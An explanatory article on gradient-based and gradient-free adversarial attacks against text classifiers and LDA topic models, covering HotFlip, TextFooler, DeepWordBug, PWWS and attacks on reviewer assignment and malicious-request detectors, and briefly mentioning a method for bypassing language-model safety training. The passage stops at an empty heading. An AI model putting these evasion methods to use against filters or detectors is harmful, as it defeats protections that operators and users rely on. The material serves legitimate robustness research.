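# Gradient-free attacks on text classifiers and topic models

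## Text classifiers, topic models and what an attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. A topic model describes a text by the subjects it covers and the share of each. Small changes of wording can mislead both. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still read it the same way. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack changes the training data.

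Evasion attacks on text differ mainly in how the attacker picks the words to change. A gradient attack picks them using the derivative of the model's loss with respect to its input. A word-importance attack removes or masks each word, ranks the words by how much the model's score changes, and edits the top ones. A gradient-free attack uses no derivative, only the model's outputs or published parameters. Two research groups that attacked the topic model LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation) ruled out gradients for it. Judging that claim requires knowing how each kind of model computes its answer.

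### From words to class probabilities

A neural network works on numbers, so a neural text classifier first replaces each word with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers called the word's embedding. Training sets these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts usually end up with similar vectors. (Many recent classifiers cut words into shorter pieces first, but the principle is the same.) Write x_i for the vector of the i-th word. The layers of the network combine these vectors, using weights that also come from training, until one score s_c remains for each class c. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

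p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_c′ exp(s_c′)

Scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier outputs the label "positive".

The loss L measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class: it is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows as p_y falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss responds to the input. The gradient ∂L/∂x_i answers this for the i-th word. It has as many entries as x_i, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when the matching entry of x_i goes up slightly. For a small change d to the vector,

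L(x_i + d) ≈ L(x_i) + d · ∂L/∂x_i

and a single backward run through the network yields the gradients for all the words at once.

An attack on an image classifier consists of little more than moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. This is possible because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. NIST notes that images have the advantage of a continuous domain, so gradient methods apply to them directly. Words can't be changed in such small steps. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "decent" at (0.3, 0.3), and the gradient at "good" was (−2, 0.5). A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (0.8, 0.25). No word has that vector, and the nearest one is still "good". To change the text, the attacker has to jump as far as "decent", and the gradient's linear estimate of the loss is much less reliable over that distance.

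*EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), one of the two attacks on LDA, reviews earlier methods that get around this by moving the embedding freely and then projecting the result back to a real word. Other attacks instead use the gradient only to score whole-word or whole-letter swaps.

### Three levels of access

Only someone who has the model can compute its gradient. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) both sort text attacks by what the attacker can obtain.

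A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change. An attacker with score access can send texts to the model and read the class probabilities, a setting often called "soft-label" in the literature. TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) needs this kind of access. According to the summary in *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla-language classifiers, it ranks words by importance and then substitutes synonyms. A label-only attacker, often called "hard-label", can also send texts but sees only the winning class. HLBB (Maheshwary et al., 2021) works with labels alone by running a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects altered texts over many rounds.

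In practice, an attacker with score access learns much more than a label-only attacker. If deleting the word "dull" from a review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.93 to 0.71, an attacker who sees the scores learns that "dull" matters, while one who sees only the labels gets "negative" both times and learns very little.

NIST's reason for studying white-box access, which may look unrealistic, is that it tests a system against the worst case. In mixed cases, an attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Another mixed case is reviewer assignment, where a conference uses a topic model to match submissions to reviewers. *No more Reviewer #2*, by Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, is the second attack on LDA and considers an author who cannot query the conference's system and works from public information, such as the names on the programme committee.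 This author needs to build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the conference's system that the author can compute with.

### Limits on the edits

Attackers limit their edits, usually by restricting how many words they change and how far the meaning may drift. If they could rewrite the whole text, the correct label might change too, so a different prediction would not show that the classifier had made a mistake.

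For the first, Liang and colleagues use the share of positions at which the altered text X′ differs from the original X. With N words in the text,

Pert(X, X′) = (1/N) × (number of positions i where w_i ≠ w_i′)

so five replacements in a fifty-word review give 10 per cent. For the second, they turn both texts into sentence vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Among the candidate replacements for a word, they keep the one that leaves this similarity highest.

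The attacks on LDA have comparable limits. Zhou and colleagues cap the share of words replaced and require each new word to be within a set distance of the old one in embedding space. At a cap of 1 per cent, an attacker may replace fifty words in a 5,000-word paper. Eisenhofer and colleagues limit the total change in word counts across the paper. They also limit the change in any single word's count, so that no term appears suspiciously often.

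All of these measures only approximate a reader's judgement. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together, because words like "cheap" and "expensive" occur in much the same sentences. Liang and colleagues therefore take their synonyms from vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep synonyms and antonyms apart. Even so, a text can meet every numerical limit and still read oddly or mean something else.

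A limit on edits does not specify the attacker's goal. The attack by Liang and colleagues is untargeted, meaning that any label other than the original counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular decision chosen in advance.

### How LDA describes a document

LDA treats a text of N words as a bag of words, which records only the count n_v of each word v. Word order is lost, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), who introduced the model in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, point out that because of this, it may assign the words of a name such as "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to different topics, even though they belong together.

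A topic, in LDA, is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The probability of word v under topic k is φ_kv. The model rests on an imaginary account of how someone writes a document:

1. Draw a topic mixture θ, which gives each of the K topics its share θ_k of the document.
2. For each of the N word positions, draw a topic at random according to θ.
3. At each position, draw a word at random according to the φ of the topic drawn there.

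The mixture θ comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how even those numbers tend to be. A small α makes documents with only a few topics more likely.

In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths give an example with two topics. The first gives probability 1/3 each to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the second gives 1/3 each to "river", "stream" and "bank". The probability of word v in a document is Σ_k θ_k φ_kv, where θ_k is the proportion of topic k in the document and φ_kv is the probability of v in that topic. If a document mixes the two topics equally, "money" has probability 1/6 and "bank" has probability 1/3 because it appears in both topics.

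People don't write documents the way LDA assumes, but its generative model can be inverted to infer topics from existing text. Training estimates φ, the word distribution of each topic, from a large collection of documents. When a new document arrives, φ is usually held fixed, because one document would barely change the estimate, and only θ, the document's mix of topics, is inferred. An evasion attack on LDA therefore edits the document's words to raise or lower a topic's share in θ.

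Exact inference of θ is out of reach. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a mixture θ and an assignment z of topics to words, given the text, is

p(θ, z | text) = p(θ, z, text) / p(text)

and the denominator adds up every way in which the model could have produced the text. Fifty words and a hundred topics already allow 100^50, or 10^100, assignments of topics to words, and the sum does not break into separate small sums, one per word.

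Sontag and Roy, in *Complexity of Inference in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, proved that finding even the single most probable assignment is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The problem becomes tractable when a document uses only a few topics. The most probable θ is easy to find when α is at least 1 and hard in general when α is smaller. Small values are common in practice. In a 200-topic model of abstracts from a machine-learning conference, they found fitted values between 0.0009 and 0.135. Users of LDA rely instead on approximations, mostly Gibbs sampling or variational inference, neither of which is guaranteed to find the best answer.

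### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling replaces the impossible sum with repeated random draws. It begins by giving every word in the document a random topic. It then visits the words one at a time, sets aside the current word's topic and draws a new one. Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, derived the rule for this draw. For a new document with φ fixed, and with v the word at position i, it is

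P(z_i = k) ∝ φ_kv × (N_k + α) / (N − 1 + Kα)

Here z_i is the topic of the i-th word, and N_k is the number of other words in the document that currently have topic k. The sign ∝ means that the values must be scaled to add up to one across all topics. The chance of topic k is proportional to how typical the word is of that topic, times how common the topic already is in the rest of the document.

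For example, a ten-word document might contain "money" and "loan" five times between them, "bank" four times and "river" once. With α = 0.5 and the two topics above, suppose the sampler reaches one "bank" when seven of the other nine words have the money topic and two have the river topic. The first factor is 1/3 for both topics, so the probabilities depend only on the second, which is 7.5/10 for the money topic and 2.5/10 for the river topic. This "bank" therefore gets the money topic with probability 0.75. The word "river" always gets the river topic, because its probability under the money topic is zero.

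After many passes the draws settle into the distribution that exact inference would have given. The user discards the early passes, known as the burn-in, and reads the mixture off the counts, with N_k now covering all N words:

θ_k = (N_k + α) / (N + Kα)

If eight words are assigned to the money topic and two to the river topic, θ is about (0.77, 0.23). Another run on the same document may assign seven and three. This variation matters most for short texts, where a few chance assignments can change the result. Steyvers and Griffiths advise averaging over several samples when comparing documents.

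### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. It replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, in which θ and the topics of the individual words are independent of each other, and adjusts the simpler one until it lies as close as possible to the exact one. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The simpler distribution has two sets of adjustable numbers. One is r_ik, the share of the i-th word that belongs to topic k. The other is γ_k, roughly the number of words in the document that belong to topic k, plus α. Blei and colleagues set the derivatives of the divergence to zero and obtained two update equations, in which v is again the word at position i:

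r_ik ∝ φ_kv × exp(Ψ(γ_k))

γ_k = α + Σ_i r_ik

The first equation divides each word among the topics according to how typical the word is of each topic and how much of the document belongs to that topic. The second adds up these shares to get a new total for each topic. Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Except when γ is small, exp(Ψ(γ)) is close to γ − 1/2, so the first equation resembles the Gibbs rule with fractional shares in place of random draws.

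Each equation needs the other's result, so the procedure alternates between them. It starts with every word split equally among the topics. In the ten-word document, after one round, "money" and "loan" belong wholly to the first topic, "river" belongs wholly to the second, and each "bank" is still split evenly, which gives γ = (7.5, 3.5). In the next round, the first topic's larger total shifts each "bank" to about 0.70 for the first topic and 0.30 for the second, and γ becomes about (8.3, 2.7). The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing, and dividing each γ_k by the sum of all the γ values gives the estimate of θ. Blei and colleagues found that the number of rounds was on the order of the number of words in the document. The procedure uses no random draws, so the same text and starting values always give the same θ.

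### One pass against a loop

A neural classifier maps a text to its output in one forward pass. The pass applies the same sequence of operations to every text of a given length, and a derivative is available at each step from the embeddings onwards. LDA has no such direct way to compute θ from word counts, so a program has to run the sampler or the update loop again for every document and every altered version that an attacker wants to try.

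Zhou and colleagues based their argument on this difference. They attacked LDA with Gibbs sampling, which takes hundreds or thousands of passes per document, and called gradient attacks on it "infeasible" and trial and error extremely inefficient. They left variational inference for later work, though they said in a footnote that attacking it would be equally challenging, if not more so, because the inference is itself an optimisation. Eisenhofer and colleagues then made the claim about Autobid, which does use variational inference. Autobid is an open-source reviewer-assignment program that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, used in 2017 and 2018. They wrote that typical gradient attacks are "not applicable" because a probabilistic inference procedure computes θ. Mei and Zhu had already published a poisoning attack on LDA with variational inference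 in 2015, and their method can be used to test this claim.

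## HotFlip: choosing edits by the classifier's gradient

Whether gradient attacks can be used against LDA depends on what they require from the target model. HotFlip is the standard example of a gradient attack on text. An earlier attack on recurrent neural networks had already faced the main difficulty, which is that a gradient gives a direction, but an attacker can only choose among existing words.

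### A forerunner on recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network processes a text one word at a time and passes a state, a vector of numbers, from each word to the next. It uses the same weights at every step, so a diagram of the computation contains a loop, and the chain rule for derivatives does not apply directly to a loop. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) unfolds the loop so that the chain rule applies. A text of 71 words becomes a chain of 71 steps, each of which takes the previous state as input.

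Papernot and colleagues attacked a film review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 entries. The derivative of the output with respect to a word's embedding shows whether each entry should go up or down to weaken the current label. The dictionary is unlikely to contain a word exactly in that direction, so they chose the word whose embedding differed from the old one in the most similar direction, comparing only the signs of the entries. They replaced one word at a time in this way until the label changed.

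They replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13 per cent of the average length of 71.06 words, and the classifier then mislabelled all 2,000 reviews. However, the classifier had been trained on these same reviews, and the method did nothing to preserve their meaning or grammar. One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" instead of "I wouldn't rent this one". Comparing signs is also crude, because an entry with a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one with a derivative of 5.

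### The first-order estimate

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much each replacement would change the loss. It mainly attacked classifiers that process text character by character. Such a classifier represents the character at position i as a one-hot vector o_i, with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol present is 1 and the others are 0.

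To replace symbol a with symbol b, an attacker subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. Call this change v. By the linear approximation of the loss, the change is about v · ∂L/∂o_i, and since v has only two entries that are not zero, this comes to

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂o_ib − ∂L/∂o_ia

or the derivative for the new symbol minus the derivative for the old one.

It may seem odd to take a derivative for a symbol that is not in the text, since no text contains a hundredth of a "b". The network can still compute with such an input. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, looking up a symbol's embedding in a table gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by that table. Looking something up has no derivative, but multiplication does. If e_b is the embedding of symbol b and g_i is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i, then ∂L/∂o_ib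 = e_b · g_i, and the estimate becomes

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g_i

This is the approximation for a small change d to an embedding, except that d is now the full change from one symbol to another. It works the same way for words.

A single backward pass gives g_i for every position. Multiplying each g_i by each embedding gives a table with one row per position and one column per symbol, and the attacker picks the best swap from it. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible swaps. Computing each exact loss would take 13,800 forward passes, whereas estimating them all takes one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication.

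### When the estimate ranks words correctly

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a review the correct label "negative" with probability 0.64, so the loss is 0.45. The review contains the word "dull", whose embedding is (0.1, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss at that embedding is (2, 0.5). Suppose also that moving the embedding by (d₁, d₂) changes the loss by exactly 2d₁ + 0.5d₂ − 3d₁². The first two terms are the linear estimate, and the third is the curvature, which the estimate omits.

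| Replacement | Embedding | Jump from "dull" | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.0) | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| dry | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| boring | (0.0, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| quiet | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.1) | +1.45 | −0.02 |

The estimates for "slow", "dry" and "boring" are somewhat too high but in the right order. Choosing "slow" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.48 (a loss of 0.73), which flips the label.

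The estimate puts "quiet" far ahead of "slow" and "dry", but "quiet" is the worst of the three and would slightly lower the loss. The jump to "quiet" is three and a half times as long as the jump to "slow", so the squared term is about twelve times as large and outweighs the estimated gain. Curvature in the classifier's score makes this misranking possible. If the score were a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the estimates would rank the words correctly despite being the wrong size, because the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls relative to the other.

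*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how often the gradient estimate identifies the best replacement in attacks on dense retrievers, which are search models that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages closest to the query. The estimate ranked the best replacement first only 9 per cent of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58 per cent of the time. Since vocabularies run to tens of thousands of entries, testing only the top ten saves a lot of work.

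Many later attacks therefore use the gradient to choose a shortlist and then run the model on every candidate. Su and colleagues tested 150 candidates at each step, five for each position in a passage of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding prompts that get around a language model's safety training, also re-scores a shortlist by running the model. *GlitchMiner* (2024) limits the search to tokens near the current one, where the linear estimate is most accurate. ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, searches for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. It uses gradient swaps for only half of its edits and samples the other replacements from the language model's own predictions.

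### Chaining several swaps

One swap is often not enough. Each edit changes the gradient, so the attacker has to compute a new table of estimates before choosing the next edit.

Ebrahimi and colleagues combined edits by beam search. The attacker keeps the b most promising versions of the text, computes a table for each, and extends them with the swaps that have the highest estimates. A version's score is the sum of its edits' estimates, each computed on the text just before that edit. The attacker keeps the b highest-scoring extended versions and repeats this for up to r edits. A greedy search, which keeps only one version, can get stuck when the first edit scores well but no good edits follow it.

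The search takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. With ten versions and eight edits, that is about 80 of each. Computing the exact loss of every swap in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take about 10 × 8 × 200 × 70 = 1.12 million forward passes.

HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as a series of swaps. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, which amounts to one swap at each affected place, and deleting a letter shifts the rest to the left. Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the summed estimate by √(2n), where n is the number of swaps, to make edits of different lengths comparable.

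### HotFlip's results

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG's News, which contains short news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The target classifier, a strong one for its time, combined a convolutional network over characters with a recurrent network. They allowed changes to at most 10 per cent of the characters and required every altered word to be a misspelling rather than another word in the vocabulary, since a real word would be more likely to change the meaning.

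With a beam size of ten, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the items, even counting only errors made with at least 0.9 confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18 per cent of the characters on average. In one item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "world" at 57 per cent to "science and technology" at 95 per cent. Crowd workers classified the altered items almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71 per cent against 87.49 per cent. The comparison with an attacker who lacked the classifier's weights was an easier test, because that attacker only tried random character changes.

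Words were much harder to attack. For a word-level sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not replace function words such as "the" or swap a word for another form of itself. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of these were odd, such as a very negative review that the classifier got wrong after "nice" was changed to "wonderful".

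The attacker had the gradient in both this test and the character test, but the possible edits differed. A character-level model computes a vector for any string, so a single typing error can move a word's vector close to that of an unrelated word. With a word-level model, the attacker can only substitute words from the dictionary, and the requirement to preserve meaning rules out nearly all of them.

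### Optimising a distribution over words

HotFlip computes the gradient at a real text and uses it to choose an edit that produces another real text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, instead searched over a continuous representation of the text. They gave each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent, and converted them back into text only at the end.

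The probabilities come from a matrix A with a row for each position and a column for each token. A softmax turns row i into probabilities π_ij, and the network receives the weighted average of the embeddings, Σ_j π_ij e_j. A position that is 70 per cent "dull" and 30 per cent "slow" in the example above has the vector (0.16, 0.5). No word has that vector, but the network can process it and produce a gradient.

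A network might behave quite differently on such mixtures than on real words. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise u_ij to the entries of A and divides by a temperature τ:

π̃_ij = exp((A_ij + u_ij)/τ) / Σ_v exp((A_iv + u_iv)/τ)

At a low temperature, nearly all the weight in each noisy row falls on one token, so the row is close to a random draw of a real token. The row still changes smoothly with A, whereas an actual draw would jump from one token to another and have no useful derivative.

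Guo and colleagues minimised a loss with three parts. The first compares the score of the correct class with the highest score of any other class, and reaches zero once the other class leads by a set margin. The second penalises text that is improbable under a language model, and the third penalises text whose meaning differs from the original. All three have derivatives, so the attack can balance them in one optimisation. After 100 steps, the researchers drew up to 100 texts from the resulting probabilities and stopped as soon as the classifier mislabelled one.

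On AG News, the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer model, fell from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent. BERT-Attack, which uses scores and no gradient, had lowered it to 10.6 per cent. Producing one example took about 20 seconds, roughly as long as with BERT-Attack. However, the method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Its check on meaning also allows edits that a reader would notice. In one news item, the method changed Turkey's accession talks with the European Union to talks with Barcelona. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which might well lead a person to change the label too.

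Guo and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not always need the victim's weights. They optimised A on GPT-2, a language model they had trained for the same tasks, and tried the resulting texts on BERT classifiers, reading only the labels. On AG News, this reduced accuracy to 8.8 per cent with an average of 107 queries, not counting the work on GPT-2, while TextFooler reached 12.6 per cent with 357. On the sentence-pair task, BERT-Attack used fewer queries than their method but left accuracy higher in most cases.

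### Gradients against scores in 2026

Gradient attacks are still more effective in recent evaluations, but the comparisons are uneven. *WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its own classifier, which labels web requests as harmless or malicious, on two public datasets. It uses one attack with gradient access, A2T-MLM, and four that need only the classifier's scores.

| Attack | Access | Success on CSIC2010 | Queries | Success on SR-BH2020 | Queries |
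|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 15.83% | 52.31 | 18.60% | 95.82 |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 16.62% | 107.81 | 26.50% | 178.44 |
| BAE-R | scores | 20.73% | 19.32 | 22.86% | 138.70 |
| CLARE | scores | 24.47% | 21.39 | 31.30% | 150.00 |
| A2T-MLM | gradient | 35.10% | 6.93 | 36.30% | 56.72 |

Luo and colleagues caution that the query counts are not directly comparable, because A2T-MLM also uses gradients. They add that their similarity scores do not measure whether an altered request is still valid or still does what the original did. An attacker has no use for a malicious request that gets past the classifier but no longer works.

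A2T-MLM also uses much less of the gradient than HotFlip does. The attack, designed by Yoo and Qi in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries for each word and edits the words with the largest totals first. It then chooses replacements without the gradient, using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. A large total means that the loss is sensitive to the word's embedding, but the total does not preserve the gradient's direction. As the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes, the effect of a particular replacement therefore cannot be predicted precisely.

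Yoo and Qi report speed as the main benefit. TextFooler orders words by deleting each in turn and running the model again. Replacing this step with the gradient ordering cut the time to attack 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. Earlier tests that they cite found the two orderings about equally successful, so it is doubtful that the ordering alone explains A2T-MLM's lead over the other attacks on WADBERT. The closest comparison is with BAE, which also takes its replacements from a masked language model, but according to Yoo and Qi the two differ in their similarity checks as well as their word order. The WADBERT results are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would do if it used the full gradient to choose its replacements.

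### What a gradient attack requires

Across these attacks, the victim has to meet three conditions.

1. **The attacker knows the weights.** Without them there is nothing to differentiate. A surrogate can take the victim's place if texts that fool one tend to fool the other, as they did when Guo and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to BERT.

2. **A differentiable path leads from the input to the output.** Every operation along the way needs a usable derivative. Some obstacles are easy to remove: multiplication by a one-hot vector can replace a table lookup, and unfolding deals with a loop, as long as each step inside the loop is differentiable. A random draw of a word or category does break the path, because its result jumps. An attacker then needs a smooth approximation such as the Gumbel-softmax.

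3. **The output responds to small changes in the input.** A bare label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to work with probabilities or scores. Even probabilities can become nearly flat when the classifier is very confident. Papernot and colleagues therefore differentiated the scores that go into the softmax, which made the calculation more stable. The response to a small change must also say something about the effect of a whole edit, or the attacker will end up choosing words like "quiet".

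## TextFooler and its kin: ranking words by their effect on the score

Word-importance attacks need only the classifier's scores, so an attacker who cannot compute a gradient can use them. TextFooler is the best known, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which first ranks the words of the text. Let P_y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the original label y for the text X, and let X∖i be the text without its i-th word. The importance of that word is

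I_i = P_y(X) − P_y(X∖i)

If the deletion alone changes the label to y′, TextFooler also counts what the new label gains:

I_i = [P_y(X) − P_y(X∖i)] + [P_y′(X∖i) − P_y′(X)]

With two classes, the two brackets are equal, so the importance doubles. TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Starting from the top of the list, it then does the following for each word:

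1. It collects up to 50 of the closest words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word's vector, using vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart.
2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards it if the sentence's meaning moves too far. The measure is the cosine similarity between sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network.
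4. It queries the classifier with each text that is left. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers P_y most, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if the list runs out before the label changes.

### An example with five words

Suppose a classifier labels "A tired and clumsy sequel" as negative with probability 0.90. Deleting each word in turn gives these invented scores:

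| Deleted word | Remaining text | P(negative) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | tired and clumsy sequel | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| tired | a and clumsy sequel | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| and | a tired clumsy sequel | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| clumsy | a tired and sequel | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| sequel | a tired and clumsy | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Without "clumsy", the label changes to positive, so the word's importance is (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. Removing the stop words "a" and "and" leaves the ranking "clumsy", "tired", "sequel".

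Say the candidates for "clumsy" are "awkward", "inept", "unwieldy" and "clumsily". "Clumsily" is an adverb and fails the part-of-speech check, and "unwieldy" fails the sentence check. "Inept" gives 0.88 and "awkward" gives 0.66. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "awkward" and moves on to "tired". "Weary" gives 0.47 and "exhausted" gives 0.41, and both change the label. "Exhausted" lowers the score further, but TextFooler chooses "weary" if it leaves the sentence closer to the original. The result is "A weary and awkward sequel", after ten queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and four for the candidates.

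### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table compares BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network.

| Dataset | Average length | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 20 words | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| | | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
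| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 words | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| AG's News | 43 words | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | | LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| Fake news | 885 words | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | | LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |

BERT resisted the attack somewhat better than the LSTM on every dataset and took more queries to fool. The number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at about two to eight per word. Accuracy stayed highest on fake news because the attack could easily make a real article look fake but could seldom do the reverse.

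Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. The full attack cut BERT's accuracy on single-sentence reviews to 11.5 per cent. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent, and on AG's News only to 80.8 per cent. The sentence check has a smaller effect on success. Removing it lowered accuracy on the reviews further, to 6.2 per cent, but made the replacements stranger. In one review, the full attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", while the version without the check produced "melrose mise".

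### Typing errors and other ways of ranking

DeepWordBug came before TextFooler and makes typing errors instead of substituting synonyms. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) proposed several ways to score a word. Their Replace-1 score swaps the word for the classifier's token for unknown words and measures the drop in the classifier's score. The temporal head score compares the classifier's outputs on the text up to that word, with and without the word itself. The temporal tail score does the same with the text from the word to the end, and a combined score is a weighted sum of the two.

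DeepWordBug then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in the top-ranked words. It doesn't test which edit works best. For a word-level classifier the choice hardly matters, because nearly every misspelling falls outside the dictionary and becomes the same unknown token. The Replace-1 score is therefore the exact effect of the first edit. With words ranked by the temporal tail score and a budget of 30 character edits, the attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from 90.5 to 21.3 per cent. That budget is generous for items averaging about 41 words, but misspelling random words within the same budget left accuracy at 89.3 per cent.

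*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) saves queries on long texts by starting with whole sentences. It scores each sentence separately with the classifier, sets aside those whose label differs from the document's, and begins with the one that most strongly supports that label. Within a sentence, it ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the score. It then tries five edits on each word and keeps whichever lowers the score most: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike, or replacing the word with one that has a similar vector.

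TextBugger's success rate on full-length film reviews ranged from 65.7 to 100 per cent across ten sentiment services and models. It succeeded every time against Amazon's service, changing 1.2 per cent of the words on average, and 70.1 per cent of the time against Google's. These results are for the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them.

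A word can matter a lot to the classifier and still be a poor target, if none of its synonyms changes the score much. Probability-weighted word saliency, or PWWS, takes account of this. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and found the one for each word that lowered the original label's probability most. Call that drop ΔP_i. They also measured the word's saliency S_i, the drop when the unknown token takes its place, and ordered the words by

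H_i = ΔP_i × exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Names of people, places and organisations have few synonyms, so Ren and colleagues replaced them with names of the same type that were common in texts from other classes.

In the five-word example, replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" lowers the score by 0.24. If masking had the same effect as deletion, S would be 0.50 for "clumsy" and 0.12 for "tired", so the weight for "clumsy" would be exp(0.38), or about 1.46, times the weight for "tired". PWWS would start with "tired" if its best synonym lowered the score by more than 0.24 × 1.46 = 0.35. Saliency therefore affects the order much less than in TextFooler's ranking, and the effect of the actual replacement matters more.

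On full-length film reviews, PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55 to 5.50 per cent by replacing 3.81 per cent of the words. Ordering the words by saliency alone, with the same synonyms, lowered accuracy to 9.64 per cent and replaced 14.38 per cent of the words. PWWS needs more queries, however, because it must test every synonym of every word before it makes its first edit.

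Attackers who cannot query the victim can try texts that fooled another model. Gao and colleagues found that DeepWordBug's texts lowered the accuracy of other LSTMs from about 90 per cent to between 20 and 50 per cent. TextFooler's texts were less effective against other models. Of the full-length reviews that fooled one classifier, others still labelled 75 to 90 per cent correctly. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, whereas DeepWordBug makes as many changes as its limit allows. DeepWordBug's misspellings are also unknown words to any classifier with a fixed dictionary.

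### Deletion as a finite difference

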